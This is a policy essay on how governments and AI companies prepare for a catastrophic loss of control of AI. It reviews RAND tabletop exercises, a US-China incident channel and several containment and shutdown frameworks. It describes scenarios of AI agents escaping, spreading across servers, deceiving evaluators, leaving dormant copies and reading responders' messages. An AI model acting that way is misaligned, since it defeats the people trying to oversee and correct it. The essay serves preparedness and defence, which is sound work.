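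Chinese regulators had already reacted to a milder problem with AI agents. In early 2026, many Chinese technology companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can work with a user's email and files. China's national cyber response centre warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete important emails or production data. Central regulators then restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and an industry alliance told organisations to watch for abnormal behaviour and shut the agent down if they saw any. Zhang and colleagues describe the government's response as quick. But people could still uninstall OpenClaw, so the episode is weak evidence of how China would handle an agent that resisted removal.

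### Why is there a gap?

The best-supported explanation for this gap is that no agency is responsible for the problem. The Chinese plan names a ministry for disease, industrial accidents, pollution and cybersecurity, but none for AI. In the United States, CNAS was still asking for a lead agency in November 2025, and CISA has no seat on the task force that now coordinates AI policy. This evidence doesn't show that the lack of a responsible agency caused the gap, since a government that had decided to plan for a loss of control could have quickly appointed one.

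There is also direct evidence that some advisers thought the risk too speculative. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a large Chinese think tank with ties to the state accepts that highly capable AI could escape control, but ranks this as a medium-to-low priority because it considers an escape unlikely soon. Other Chinese experts are more worried. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, later warned that self-improving AI systems could escape control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. CNAS takes a middle position, calling for contingency plans while warning against US policies built "solely on speculative fears." The escapes of 2026 make it harder to dismiss the risk as speculation, but they caused little damage and don't show that a catastrophe is close.

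Emergency planners may also have trouble because they have no past case to judge the risk by. For Britain's risk register, officials describe a reasonable worst case for each risk and estimate its likelihood over the next two years for malicious acts or five years for other events. They can consult generations of records for floods but have none for a loss of control, and the right number of years to consider is in dispute. This makes the risk hard to chart, but it is a weaker reason for having no plan, since governments planned for nuclear war between superpowers without ever having seen one.

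Another possibility is that planners work from consequences and think their existing plans already cover loss of control. Emergency managers do work this way, as the American plans for biological incidents show. But this explanation for the omission is a guess, since no government appears to have published its reasoning. If the guess is right, the gap is at least partly deliberate.

The claim that officials fear alarm or regulation has the least evidence. Vice President Vance warned in February 2025 that excessive restrictions would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies" in generations. That is evidence of hostility to regulation, but a response plan assigns work to government agencies and needn't restrict any company. China regulates AI far more readily than the United States does and has the same gap. As for alarm, governments publish advice on anthrax and nuclear explosions,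 and no official seems to have said publicly that AI is too frightening to treat the same way.

### Would a plan for any disaster be enough?

If planners did leave loss of control to their general plans, they had good reasons besides the all-hazards principle. Staff use general plans every year for storms and cyberattacks, so they know whom to call. A plan for an event that has never happened might go unread for a decade and then not fit the event that occurs.

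In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, Jackson (2026) makes the most developed economic version of this case. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts depend tightly on one another, whatever safety devices people add. Because companies are now putting unpredictable AI agents into such systems, Jackson expects a steady run of AI accidents. He wants households, companies, utilities and governments to get better at stopping small accidents from spreading and recovering from large ones.

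He argues that even a small advantage in resilience would pay. In his illustration, one country gets advanced AI first and a second gets it later but suffers 5 per cent less damage from AI incidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the technology is worth 100 a year to each country and incidents cost the first one 95. It gains 5 a year, while the second pays 90.25 and gains 9.75. If the second country starts a year late, it overtakes the first about two years after the first began:

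5*t* = 9.75(*t* − 1), so *t* ≈ 2.05

If incidents cost only 20 a year, the second country would need 81 years to catch up. Resilience is worth much more when the damage is large, and nobody has to predict which accidents will cause it.

Jackson doesn't claim that resilience would be enough in a catastrophe. None of his four future scenarios includes human extinction or global destruction, and in the worst, the damage from AI greatly exceeds its benefits. His calculation also assumes that both countries survive each year to collect the next year's gains. His argument for spending on general resilience is strong, but it leaves open whether governments need something more for a loss of control.

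People who want a specific plan for loss of control argue that general emergency plans assume a hazard that, like a flood, doesn't react to what responders do. An AI system with access to a power company's network could detect that repair crews had restored a substation and switch it off again. It might also read officials' emails about how to stop it, or send false ones.

This reply is partly unfair to existing plans, since hackers and enemy armies also adapt. Cyber responders already know that an intruder may be reading their messages. But police can arrest a hacker and governments can negotiate with an enemy, and neither option obviously works on software that can run in many places at once. An AI system might also be built on the same model that responders use to analyse the attack.

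There is a little evidence for the reply. In July 2026, agents took over one of OpenAI's internal services, so responders have already faced AI inside their own network, though ordinary methods still worked in that case. Somani and colleagues judge that firewalls and malware detection are essential but may be insufficient, and that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices.

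On balance, general resilience should come first, because it helps in every scenario and most AI incidents will probably be ordinary. But it doesn't settle who may order a data centre taken offline, or how officials will communicate if they can't trust their own networks. A short supplement to existing plans could settle such questions at little cost, and would do no harm if a loss of control never happened.

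### The channel between Washington and Beijing

A loss of control could also cross borders, and the affected country might mistake it for an attack. Li Yan, of a leading Chinese national security think tank, has warned that people could lose control of advanced AI, and that rival powers could misjudge each other and have no mechanism for managing the crisis. She said this in an interview, summarised by Concordia AI in late 2025, that was otherwise sharply critical of the United States.

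On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios reported that the agreement came amid tensions over AI. China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The two governments had already held one meeting on AI in May 2024 and launched a new dialogue in May 2026, but a dedicated channel for incidents was a more practical step.

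Neither government appears to have published a definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting one or the name of the office that would answer. It is unclear whether the channel covers a control incident inside one country, an AI-enabled attack by criminals, or only an event that has already affected the other country. The channel would be most useful if it let one government warn the other that an AI system had escaped and was acting without anyone's orders. The other government would have to decide whether to believe the warning, because a state that had launched a deliberate attack could send the same message. Logs and technical details would make the warning more credible, but they are the information each side would least want to share.

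An agreed channel can also go unused when relations are bad. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary.

The next exchange under the dialogue was due by November 2026. It isn't clear from public statements whether it took place, and neither government appears to have announced any use of the incident channel, even for a test.

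## What happens when officials rehearse a catastrophic AI crisis?

Officials who rehearse a crisis can find gaps in their plan or discover that they don't have one. RAND runs a series of *tabletop exercises* called "Day After AGI", in which players talk through a fictional AI catastrophe. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at every intellectual task, though experts disagree about the definition. RAND's researchers have run hundreds of these simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

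### A cyberattack with no known author

The Robot Insurgency scenario deals most directly with a loss of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions that RAND held over two months, beginning in spring 2025. None required preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

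Fifty people took part. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including some former deputy secretaries, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied widely by session, from one in which all 11 players were officials to another in which only one of the 12 was.

In the first of two turns, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. The players considered whether to take military action against suspected states and whether to shut down digital systems to limit the damage.

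In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take control of factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

### Three suspects and three responses

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's role |
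|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent spreads | Essential partner |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. The players therefore wanted faster ways to trace an AI agent to its origin or owner, and to tell an accident from an attack. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These steps are probably the most useful result of the exercise, because officials could prepare them now and take them before investigators had finished.

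The scenario revealed the correct answer after a week, so the exercise couldn't test whether investigators would find it. A week looks like a fair guess, since OpenAI took about as long to identify its own agents after the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI relied on records held by two cooperative companies, and nobody had died or proposed a military response in the meantime. Smith and colleagues' players had already pointed out that most AI talent is in private companies, and that the government would need the owners of affected networks to tell it what the agents were doing.

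### Which plug to pull

In all four sessions, the players wanted to shut down machines that the agents might have infected, but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most exposed. They had no better guide than the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, so they started from that. The list covers whole industries, so officials can't use it to decide which individual facilities, such as pumping stations, to disconnect first.

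The machines also belong to private companies, and many come from abroad. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into them, since compromised software might not respond to a shutdown command. Players in two sessions discussed security and civil rights concerns about such switches.

They knew even less about how to attack the agents. Their suggestions ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can disable electronics over a wide area. They also asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and for a private channel to Beijing about rogue AI. The two governments announced their incident channel more than a year later.

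The players spent less time on legal authority than on information and the means to respond. They wanted rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in software. RAND's analysts drew seven key issues from the discussions, but none was whether the president could lawfully order a company to switch off a data centre. The format may explain this, because the players only had to make recommendations and could leave the legal question to others, whereas in a real emergency the company's lawyers would raise it quickly.

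The players concluded that the United States needed a detailed response plan before such a crisis and had not done the thinking needed to write one. Their conclusion is weak evidence about whether a classified plan exists, because two-thirds of the players were not officials and might not have known of one.

### A virus, civil unrest and a misused model

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) is the first report in the series and covers a scenario called Two Moonshots. The later reports cover different emergencies.

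*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which the accidental release of a virus designed with AI causes a pandemic. The 119 participants, more than twice as many as in Robot Insurgency, included officials, analysts and subject specialists. The larger group gives a better chance to see whether different groups run into the same problems.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* report draws on seven sessions of the Societal Warfare games, held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the games, China exploits Americans' anger about AI safety and lost jobs, then moves on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players again struggled to identify who was behind events in time to respond. They also noticed that state and local officials might face the crisis first, without clear communication from Washington.

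The players judged that hostile messages succeed because the people who receive them already distrust the government and AI companies. That may be true, but the exercise can't establish it, because the players were former officials, law students, academics and researchers discussing an imaginary public. A survey or field study would be a much better test.

Serving officials played a larger part in three exercises with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). RAND's European branch developed the exercises with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. Fifteen to twenty officials in each session played cabinet ministers.

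Their crisis involved misuse rather than a loss of control. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had funded and publicly backed FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. Then a rival model appeared that was just as capable, had few safeguards and was free to download, so pressure on the first developer would no longer solve the problem.

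Even though the officials were senior policymakers, they spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis at all, because they had no agreed threshold for one. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risk. For the public response, they preferred giving specific advice to the organisations most at risk over issuing a general warning.

CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* comes from a full-day workshop in spring 2025 that the think tank co-hosted with Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. People from government, universities and business took part. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting where two members of Congress and outside experts discussed how to prepare for risks including a loss of control. Meetings like these can introduce officials to the problem, but they give less practice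 than a drill in which the people on duty do their own jobs. Governments may hold such drills in secret, so it is hard to know how often they rehearse a loss of control.

### What AI companies rehearse

Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported on 9 October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. OpenAI confirmed only that its teams discuss "a range of potential scenarios" in what it calls preparedness exercises, and said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

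The rest of Curi's account relies on unnamed sources. They expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told her it would come within six to twelve months. The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the November elections and move quickly to shut AI down. They mainly educate members of Congress, so that the companies can influence the laws that follow a disaster.

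If that is right, the companies are mostly rehearsing the political side of a crisis. Practising for a congressional hearing does not teach an executive how to find every running copy of a model. The companies may well hold technical drills too, and OpenAI's statement is broad enough to include them.

The forecast of six to twelve months warrants more caution than the fact that exercises take place. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* repeats the forecast from Axios, so it isn't an independent source. The article also mentions a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. Greg Notch, the technology chief of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched".

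OpenAI has promised drills since at least December 2023. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, since replaced, made one team responsible for "safety drills" and set up a fast-track process for emergencies. In August 2026, Calcalist reported, citing the *Financial Times*, that OpenAI had broken up that team and divided its work among others, with separate groups taking on cybersecurity and biological risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* makes a reasonable case for the change: warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten, while specialists who sit with the engineers may get a quicker response. But the change carries a risk for rehearsals, because a serious incident would involve several teams and someone has to run the exercise for all of them. OpenAI did not say in its public statement who does that now.

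### How far to trust a rehearsal

Girven, a RAND researcher who works on the series, describes the exercises as a way to bring "structured feedback" into a field that is still largely speculative. The feedback comes from people responding to a scenario, so it is good evidence about those people and their plans.

Rehearsal is especially good at exposing assumptions that don't fit together. In every session of Robot Insurgency, the players proposed large-scale coordination with companies, allies and civil society. In only one session did anyone object that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks this would require. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. Neither group agreed on an answer.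 A government could learn from a two-hour session that it needs a backup radio network and must decide whether to ask civilians for help.

Repeating the exercise cannot show how likely its scenario is. RAND chose a loss of control because the potential harm is so large, and its researchers acknowledge that nobody knows what form it would take. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a survey that did ask about the probability that humans lose control of AI. The answers are opinions, though, and an official who has just taken part in an exercise might well give a higher estimate.

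An exercise can't establish that a countermeasure works, either. Players may decide to trigger an emergency shutdown, but according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), researchers don't yet know whether people could stop an AI system designed to evade them. The facilitator or script therefore has to supply the outcome. Technical tests can provide better evidence, and so, to some extent, can exercises like the power industry's GridEx, where utilities practise their own procedures. CISA's two AI exercises in 2024 were discussions, so they have the same weakness as RAND's.

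The scenario author's choices also affect the findings. Many of RAND's players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond to the rogue agents because the agents had already spread so far, but the author had decided how far they spread. The same players might have been fairly confident if the agents had been confined to three data centres. Staff papers set out possible courses of action for the players to discuss, which made some responses easier to think of than others. The researchers also wanted to learn which playbooks the players thought were missing, so it is unsurprising that the exercise produced a list of them.

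RAND's analysts then decided which issues mattered most, and their notes included needs that the players had only implied. They also made small changes to the scenario between the four sessions. The donors to RAND's AGI centre include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both long-standing funders of work on catastrophic AI risk. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, but the people who pay for the exercises tend to take the scenario seriously.

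Smith and colleagues plan to run Robot Insurgency again and give players some of what they lacked before, such as a quick way to attribute the attack or a ready-made playbook to criticise. If RAND randomly assigned groups to play with or without the playbook, it could measure whether having one led to faster decisions or more frequent agreement. It would learn even more by recruiting people who would take the calls in a real crisis, including a hosting company's night engineer, a role that none of these exercises appears to have included.

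## What would a plan for a catastrophic loss of control contain?

A plan for a catastrophic loss of control would need to specify which warning sign starts the response, who may order computers shut down, and how to tell when it is safe to turn them on again. Researchers have published several proposals since 2024. They broadly agree on the order of the steps but disagree on how early to take the first one.

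*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) addresses the US federal government, as does CNAS. RAND's Somani and colleagues address governments and AI developers in general. Zhang and colleagues first released their paper in November 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* and now direct it at Chinese regulators. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) deals only with catastrophes.

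| Proposal | Trigger | Who activates it | Steps | What to build beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Signs that AI-run research is about to outpace human control | A federal AI emergency unit alerts national security advisers; the president decides what follows | Halt the model's development, secure its weights, convene experts | A hotline, regular interviews with developers' staff, auditors inside companies, drills |
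| Somani and colleagues | Governments and developers still have to agree on criteria | Developers, under their own escalation protocols, with reports to government | Detect, escalate, contain | A shared definition, better tests, tracking of computing resources |
| CNAS | Left to contingency plans for particular scenarios | NIST's AI centre leads on AI risks; a White House group coordinates national security | Coordinate agencies and companies, then review the response | Money for the centre, joint exercises, protection for whistleblowers |
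| Zhang and colleagues | A model crosses a danger threshold that its developer set in advance | The developer, under rules from the regulator | Suspend or restrict the model, repair it, report, review | Compulsory safety policies and capability tests |
| Gruetzemacher | The AI's damage approaches the damage that containment would do | Automatic controls for accidents; officials of rising rank for a hostile AI | Contain, neutralise, recover | Physical shutdown controls, secure supplies of food and power |

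Wasil and Gruetzemacher come closest to describing what officials would do during an emergency. Zhang and colleagues write that they care more about fire-resistant building codes than about fire escapes, so most of their measures come before an emergency. CNAS mainly describes the institutions that would have to write the plan.

### A trigger before the damage

Zhang and colleagues take their trigger from companies' safety policies, in which a developer promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. Officials can use such a rule without first agreeing on whether disaster is near. But companies don't always keep voluntary promises. Twenty companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and Zhang and colleagues count eight that did not. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Zhang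 and colleagues reasonably conclude that binding rules should set the thresholds.

A proposal on the forum LessWrong, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, sets out eight criteria for involving other countries. A few conditions, including the escape or theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control over its model, trigger an immediate alert, before anyone has confirmed harm. The alert comes this early because the time to intervene is short and nobody can see the whole risk alone. These conditions are probably the most practical triggers, because engineers can recognise them quickly.

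Gruetzemacher instead says officials should use a containment measure when the incident's damage is of roughly the same order as the damage the measure would cause. If the incident's damage means damage already done, the response to a fast-spreading system will come too late. If it means expected damage, officials also need to judge how likely the damage is.

His rule can be extended to include that. Let *C* be the harm that containment causes, *D* the harm the AI would do if left alone, *p* the probability that the threat is real, and *q* the probability that containment works. Containment is worth its cost if

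*p* × *q* × *D* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*q* × *D*)

Suppose the AI would do 1,000 units of harm, closing several cloud regions would do 100, and the closure has an even chance of working. Officials should act if they are more than 20 per cent sure the threat is real. If hospitals had prepared well enough to halve the harm from the closure, that threshold would fall to 10 per cent. This supports Gruetzemacher's view that preparing for a shutdown makes leaders more willing to order one.

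An official could also misuse the rule by setting *D* at the end of humanity, which would justify almost any shutdown on a tiny probability. A plan therefore needs a minimum standard of evidence as well as a comparison of harms.

### Costly recovery and impossible recovery

Gruetzemacher separates losses of control that people could reverse, though with extreme sacrifices, from those they could not reverse at all. Governments need a response plan for the first kind. No response will help with the second, so the only useful work is preventing it in advance.

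As examples of that work, he suggests that robots should stop unless they regularly receive a coded permission from equipment under human control, and that power stations should have manual shutdown switches that no hacker can bypass. These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits, which hold however clever the AI is. He also wants experts to list every assumption on which recovery depends. Nobody could be sure the list was complete, and he admits it is unclear which organisation could manage such a large task.

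He then divides the recoverable cases by cause. In an *accidental* loss of control, AI systems interact too quickly for people to follow, or people come to depend on them too heavily to turn them off. In an *adversarial* one, an AI system deliberately works against human control.

Fast-moving accidents call for circuit breakers, automatic controls like those that halt stock trading in a crash. They separate the systems, and people then investigate and reset them. A hostile system calls for escalation, in which officials impose increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they confirm that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher thinks that governments could install circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, but that preparing to escalate would need authority at the level of national security.

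The division is useful, but responders may not know at first which kind they face, and he gives no method for telling the kinds apart. Until they know, they would do well to treat the system as hostile when deciding whether to switch it back on.

His three classes of response apply to both kinds:

- Class 0 affects at most one data centre.
- Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, for example by closing cloud regions or splitting up networks.
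- Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure widely, including electric power. He expects this to cause a catastrophe itself, probably affecting billions of people, and would reserve it for an imminent threat to human control of the world.

Gruetzemacher doubts that officials would escalate gradually from one data centre to two or three and then to more, because an AI system that has spread beyond its first data centre has probably spread widely.

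### Six steps and the power to order them

Together, the proposals suggest six steps. The last two columns are a judgement about the United States, where officials have so far relied mainly on developers' cooperation.

| Step | Main action | New legal powers? | Foreign cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | Check whether the developer can still stop the system | Only if the company refuses access | If the evidence is abroad |
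| Warn | Tell leaders, likely victims and cloud companies | Few | Yes, to warn people abroad |
| Restrict access | Withdraw the system's accounts, tools and users | To compel an unwilling developer | Sometimes |
| Isolate | Disconnect its servers from other networks | To compel a hosting company | If copies run abroad |
| Shut down computing | Close data centres or cloud regions | Yes, with clear limits | Almost certainly |
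| Restore services | Look for surviving copies, then restart in stages | To keep unsafe systems off | Yes, or one country may restart too early |

To verify a loss of control, responders could use the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which ranks the warning signs. Isolated incidents in real use reach level 2. Level 4 includes measurable harm and signs that an AI system is strategically hiding its behaviour. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few ways to contain the system remain, so a plan that waited for level 5 would start too late. Somani and colleagues add that models may behave differently in tests than in real use, so a reassuring test result can't rule out a loss of control.

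The government should warn cloud companies early, because Zhang and colleagues want them to watch for models copying themselves and cut off computing power to any they find. The public is harder to reach. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, asks who would speak to people while false messages are spreading online, and who decides that an incident has become an international emergency. A plan could at least name the spokesperson and a broadcast channel that doesn't depend on the internet.

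A plan would include ways to restrict and isolate the AI system. Developers already do this in mild cases, as when Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024 after a problem with its output. Somani and colleagues want containment measures to be rapid and flexible, which favours several narrow controls over a single broad one.

*Shut down computing.* This step has the weakest legal basis. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for wire communication during a war or a threat of war, but it is unclear whether data centres are such facilities, or whether an AI system not backed by a state would count as a threat of war. Congress could settle both questions in advance.

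Before reconnecting anything to restore services, responders have to remove the threat, a step Gruetzemacher calls neutralisation. A hostile system could leave dormant copies on ordinary people's devices and return once the restrictions ended. He suggests restarting computers in a limited "safe mode" while staff check the computers. In the worst case, people might have to replace the equipment or leave parts of the network off indefinitely, though he doubts that leaders would accept this.

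### One escaped model under two plans

In the main scenario from Wasil and colleagues, a developer's unreleased model makes the company's AI research about ten times faster. Tests suggest the model may soon be able to hack its way out of the company's secure systems, and the evaluators don't think they could tell if it was deceiving them. The safety team asks for a pause, but executives refuse because they fear a less careful rival. Suppose a safety researcher then calls the government, and the model escapes before anyone stops it.

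| Day | What officials learn | Wasil and colleagues | Gruetzemacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The researcher reports the test results | Question staff, halt the model's development and secure its weights within 48 hours | Nothing to contain yet, beyond the developer's own controls |
| Friday | A cloud company finds one copy on rented servers | Few good options once the weights have spread | Class 0: isolate that data centre at once |
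| Next Tuesday | Copies are running in four countries and reappear after staff delete them | The president and senior advisers decide | Class 1: close cloud regions, split networks, ask other countries to do the same |

The two plans differ most in when they start. Wasil and colleagues would intervene while the model is still inside the company, because nobody can recall its weights once they have spread. Gruetzemacher's framework starts when a system is already outside human control. He deliberately leaves out detection and verification, so an official using only his paper would have no instructions for handling the researcher's call on Monday.

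Monday's evidence is much weaker than Tuesday's, but an unnecessary halt might set one company's work back a few weeks, while an unnecessary cloud shutdown could cut off hospitals.

The difficulties are getting the warning and having the power to act on it. Wasil and colleagues wanted a hotline because employees might not know whom to call. They also counted on reports that companies had to file under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. They don't identify a law that would let the government halt a private company's research.

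Gruetzemacher's plan is more useful on Friday. He describes a brief period after an escape when a capable system still depends on a few identifiable computers. If the cloud company can disconnect them without waiting for permission, and no other copies of the system exist, the incident may end there.

By Tuesday the president faces different questions under each plan. Gruetzemacher asks which infrastructure to switch off and what proof officials need before turning it on again. Wasil and colleagues look beyond the immediate emergency. They speculate that the government would nationalise the development of such AI and seek an agreement with China that each side could verify, or restrict China's access to computing power if that failed. Nationalisation wouldn't remove copies of the AI from servers, so that decision could wait until the copies were under control. A sensible plan would start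 with Wasil and colleagues' approach on Monday and switch to Gruetzemacher's from Friday.

### If the AI has spread everywhere

RAND has also examined three options the United States could try alone and at short notice against a hostile AI that had spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) finds serious problems with each.

One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that a worldwide effect would probably take hundreds of detonations. Nobody knows how well this would work, because buildings shield the equipment inside them, perhaps including the data centres that matter most. The detonations could also do enormous damage to power grids that people would need to survive and fight back. Other nuclear powers might mistake them for the start of a nuclear attack and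 retaliate.

Another option is to shut down the global internet. This could slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate. But the internet has many alternative routes, so a complete shutdown is unlikely, and a partial one would still disrupt essential services. Responders would also lose many of their own communications.

The last option is to release other AI programs that would hunt the hostile one or compete with it for computing resources. This would be more precise, but such programs remain speculative. Vermeer warns that people could lose control of them as well. Gruetzemacher thinks a hunting program would probably need as much freedom as its target, which would increase that danger.

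These options would do great harm and have a low chance of success. Under the earlier formula, if the harm from the measure were 500, the harm from the AI 1,000 and the chance of success 20 per cent, officials would have to be more than 250 per cent sure of the threat, which is impossible, so they should never act. The figures are invented, and a threat to everyone's survival would change them, but they illustrate why Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable. Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and builds on it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent teams would be.

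Vermeer deliberately excluded local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, so his pessimism applies to last-resort measures, not to isolating a system early.

### Ready-made international tools

Most of the later steps depend on other countries, and governments are unlikely to negotiate the terms well during the emergency. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, predicts little binding agreement before a crisis. The United States sees no reason to constrain its AI industry by treaty, and China won't let outsiders inspect confidential models.

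They think a disaster could break this deadlock, as the Chernobyl accident did for nuclear safety and the 2008 financial crisis did for banking rules. They concede that a crisis is more likely to produce new rules than good ones, and cite the disjointed response to Covid-19 as a warning. They therefore propose preparing the rules beforehand.

Chatham House recommends drafting treaties in separate parts that governments can adopt to fit the crisis. The precedent is an American-led proposal to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, which was drafted years before countries agreed on it in Kigali in 2016. The precedent is encouraging, but an AI treaty would be harder. The Kigali negotiators were amending a working treaty, the Montreal Protocol, and governments can count tonnes of gas. Countries have no comparable AI treaty to amend and no simple way to check what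 a model is doing in someone else's data centre.

Other tools on the list need less agreement. International organisations could write their own protocols for cross-border AI incidents without a new treaty. Governments could set "red lines" in advance that would trigger particular procedures if crossed. Allied countries could form rapid-response teams from their AI safety institutes and give those institutes a formal role in a crisis. They could also investigate incidents jointly, so that they publicly blame the same culprit.

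These would be a better place to start. In the example above, a joint team could tell four governments by Tuesday night which servers to disconnect. The team would be far less useful if one of those countries were China, because only allies would belong to it. Chatham House therefore also wants private channels between rivals, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, and CNAS favors discussing real-time incident response even with adversaries. Washington and Beijing have already announced a channel for AI incidents.

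### Abuse, secrecy and false comfort

A government with the power to close data centres could use it against a newspaper, an opposition party or a company the president disliked. Chatham House proposes to limit such powers with triggers defined in advance, judicial boundaries and strict transparency. These limits would work only if someone outside the government had to confirm that a trigger had occurred. A judge can't do that in the first hour, but a law could let officials act first, require a court to review the shutdown order within a few days, and end the order automatically if the court did not approve it.

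False alarms would remain a danger even with honest officials. Gruetzemacher says automatic controls are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a mistake would do so much damage. He also suggests that operators may need instructions to shut down by default if they can't reach the people in charge. This is risky because a storm or an ordinary cyberattack that cut the telephone lines could then cause a national blackout. His rule that a compromised circuit breaker should disconnect the system makes sense for trading software, but a hospital might need the machine to keep running under manual control.

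Officials might publish only the plan's triggers, duties and legal limits, and keep the technical details and backup communications secret, because a hostile AI or a foreign government could read a published plan. Some measures don't need secrecy, since knowing about a hand-operated switch doesn't help an AI that can't reach it. Gruetzemacher argues that a credible plan might even deter a hostile system by making its success less certain. This is speculative because it assumes that the system weighs its chances much as a cautious enemy would. He acknowledges that a system expecting its developer to replace it soon may take significant risks.

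Some people worry that planning for recovery will make the danger seem manageable. Vermeer's findings partly support this worry, because he concludes that prevention is of "paramount importance" given how poor the countermeasures are. A company could also point to a government's response plan as a reason to release a model sooner.

A plan should still include a response, because leaving it out would not improve prevention and some incidents will happen anyway. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, combines emergency response with testing before release, continuous monitoring and rules on where companies may deploy AI.

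A plan could list the situations in which it would fail, such as an AI system controlling its own power supply, so that people do not overestimate the protection it offers. Someone would need to be responsible for preventing each situation, because responders could do little once it happened.
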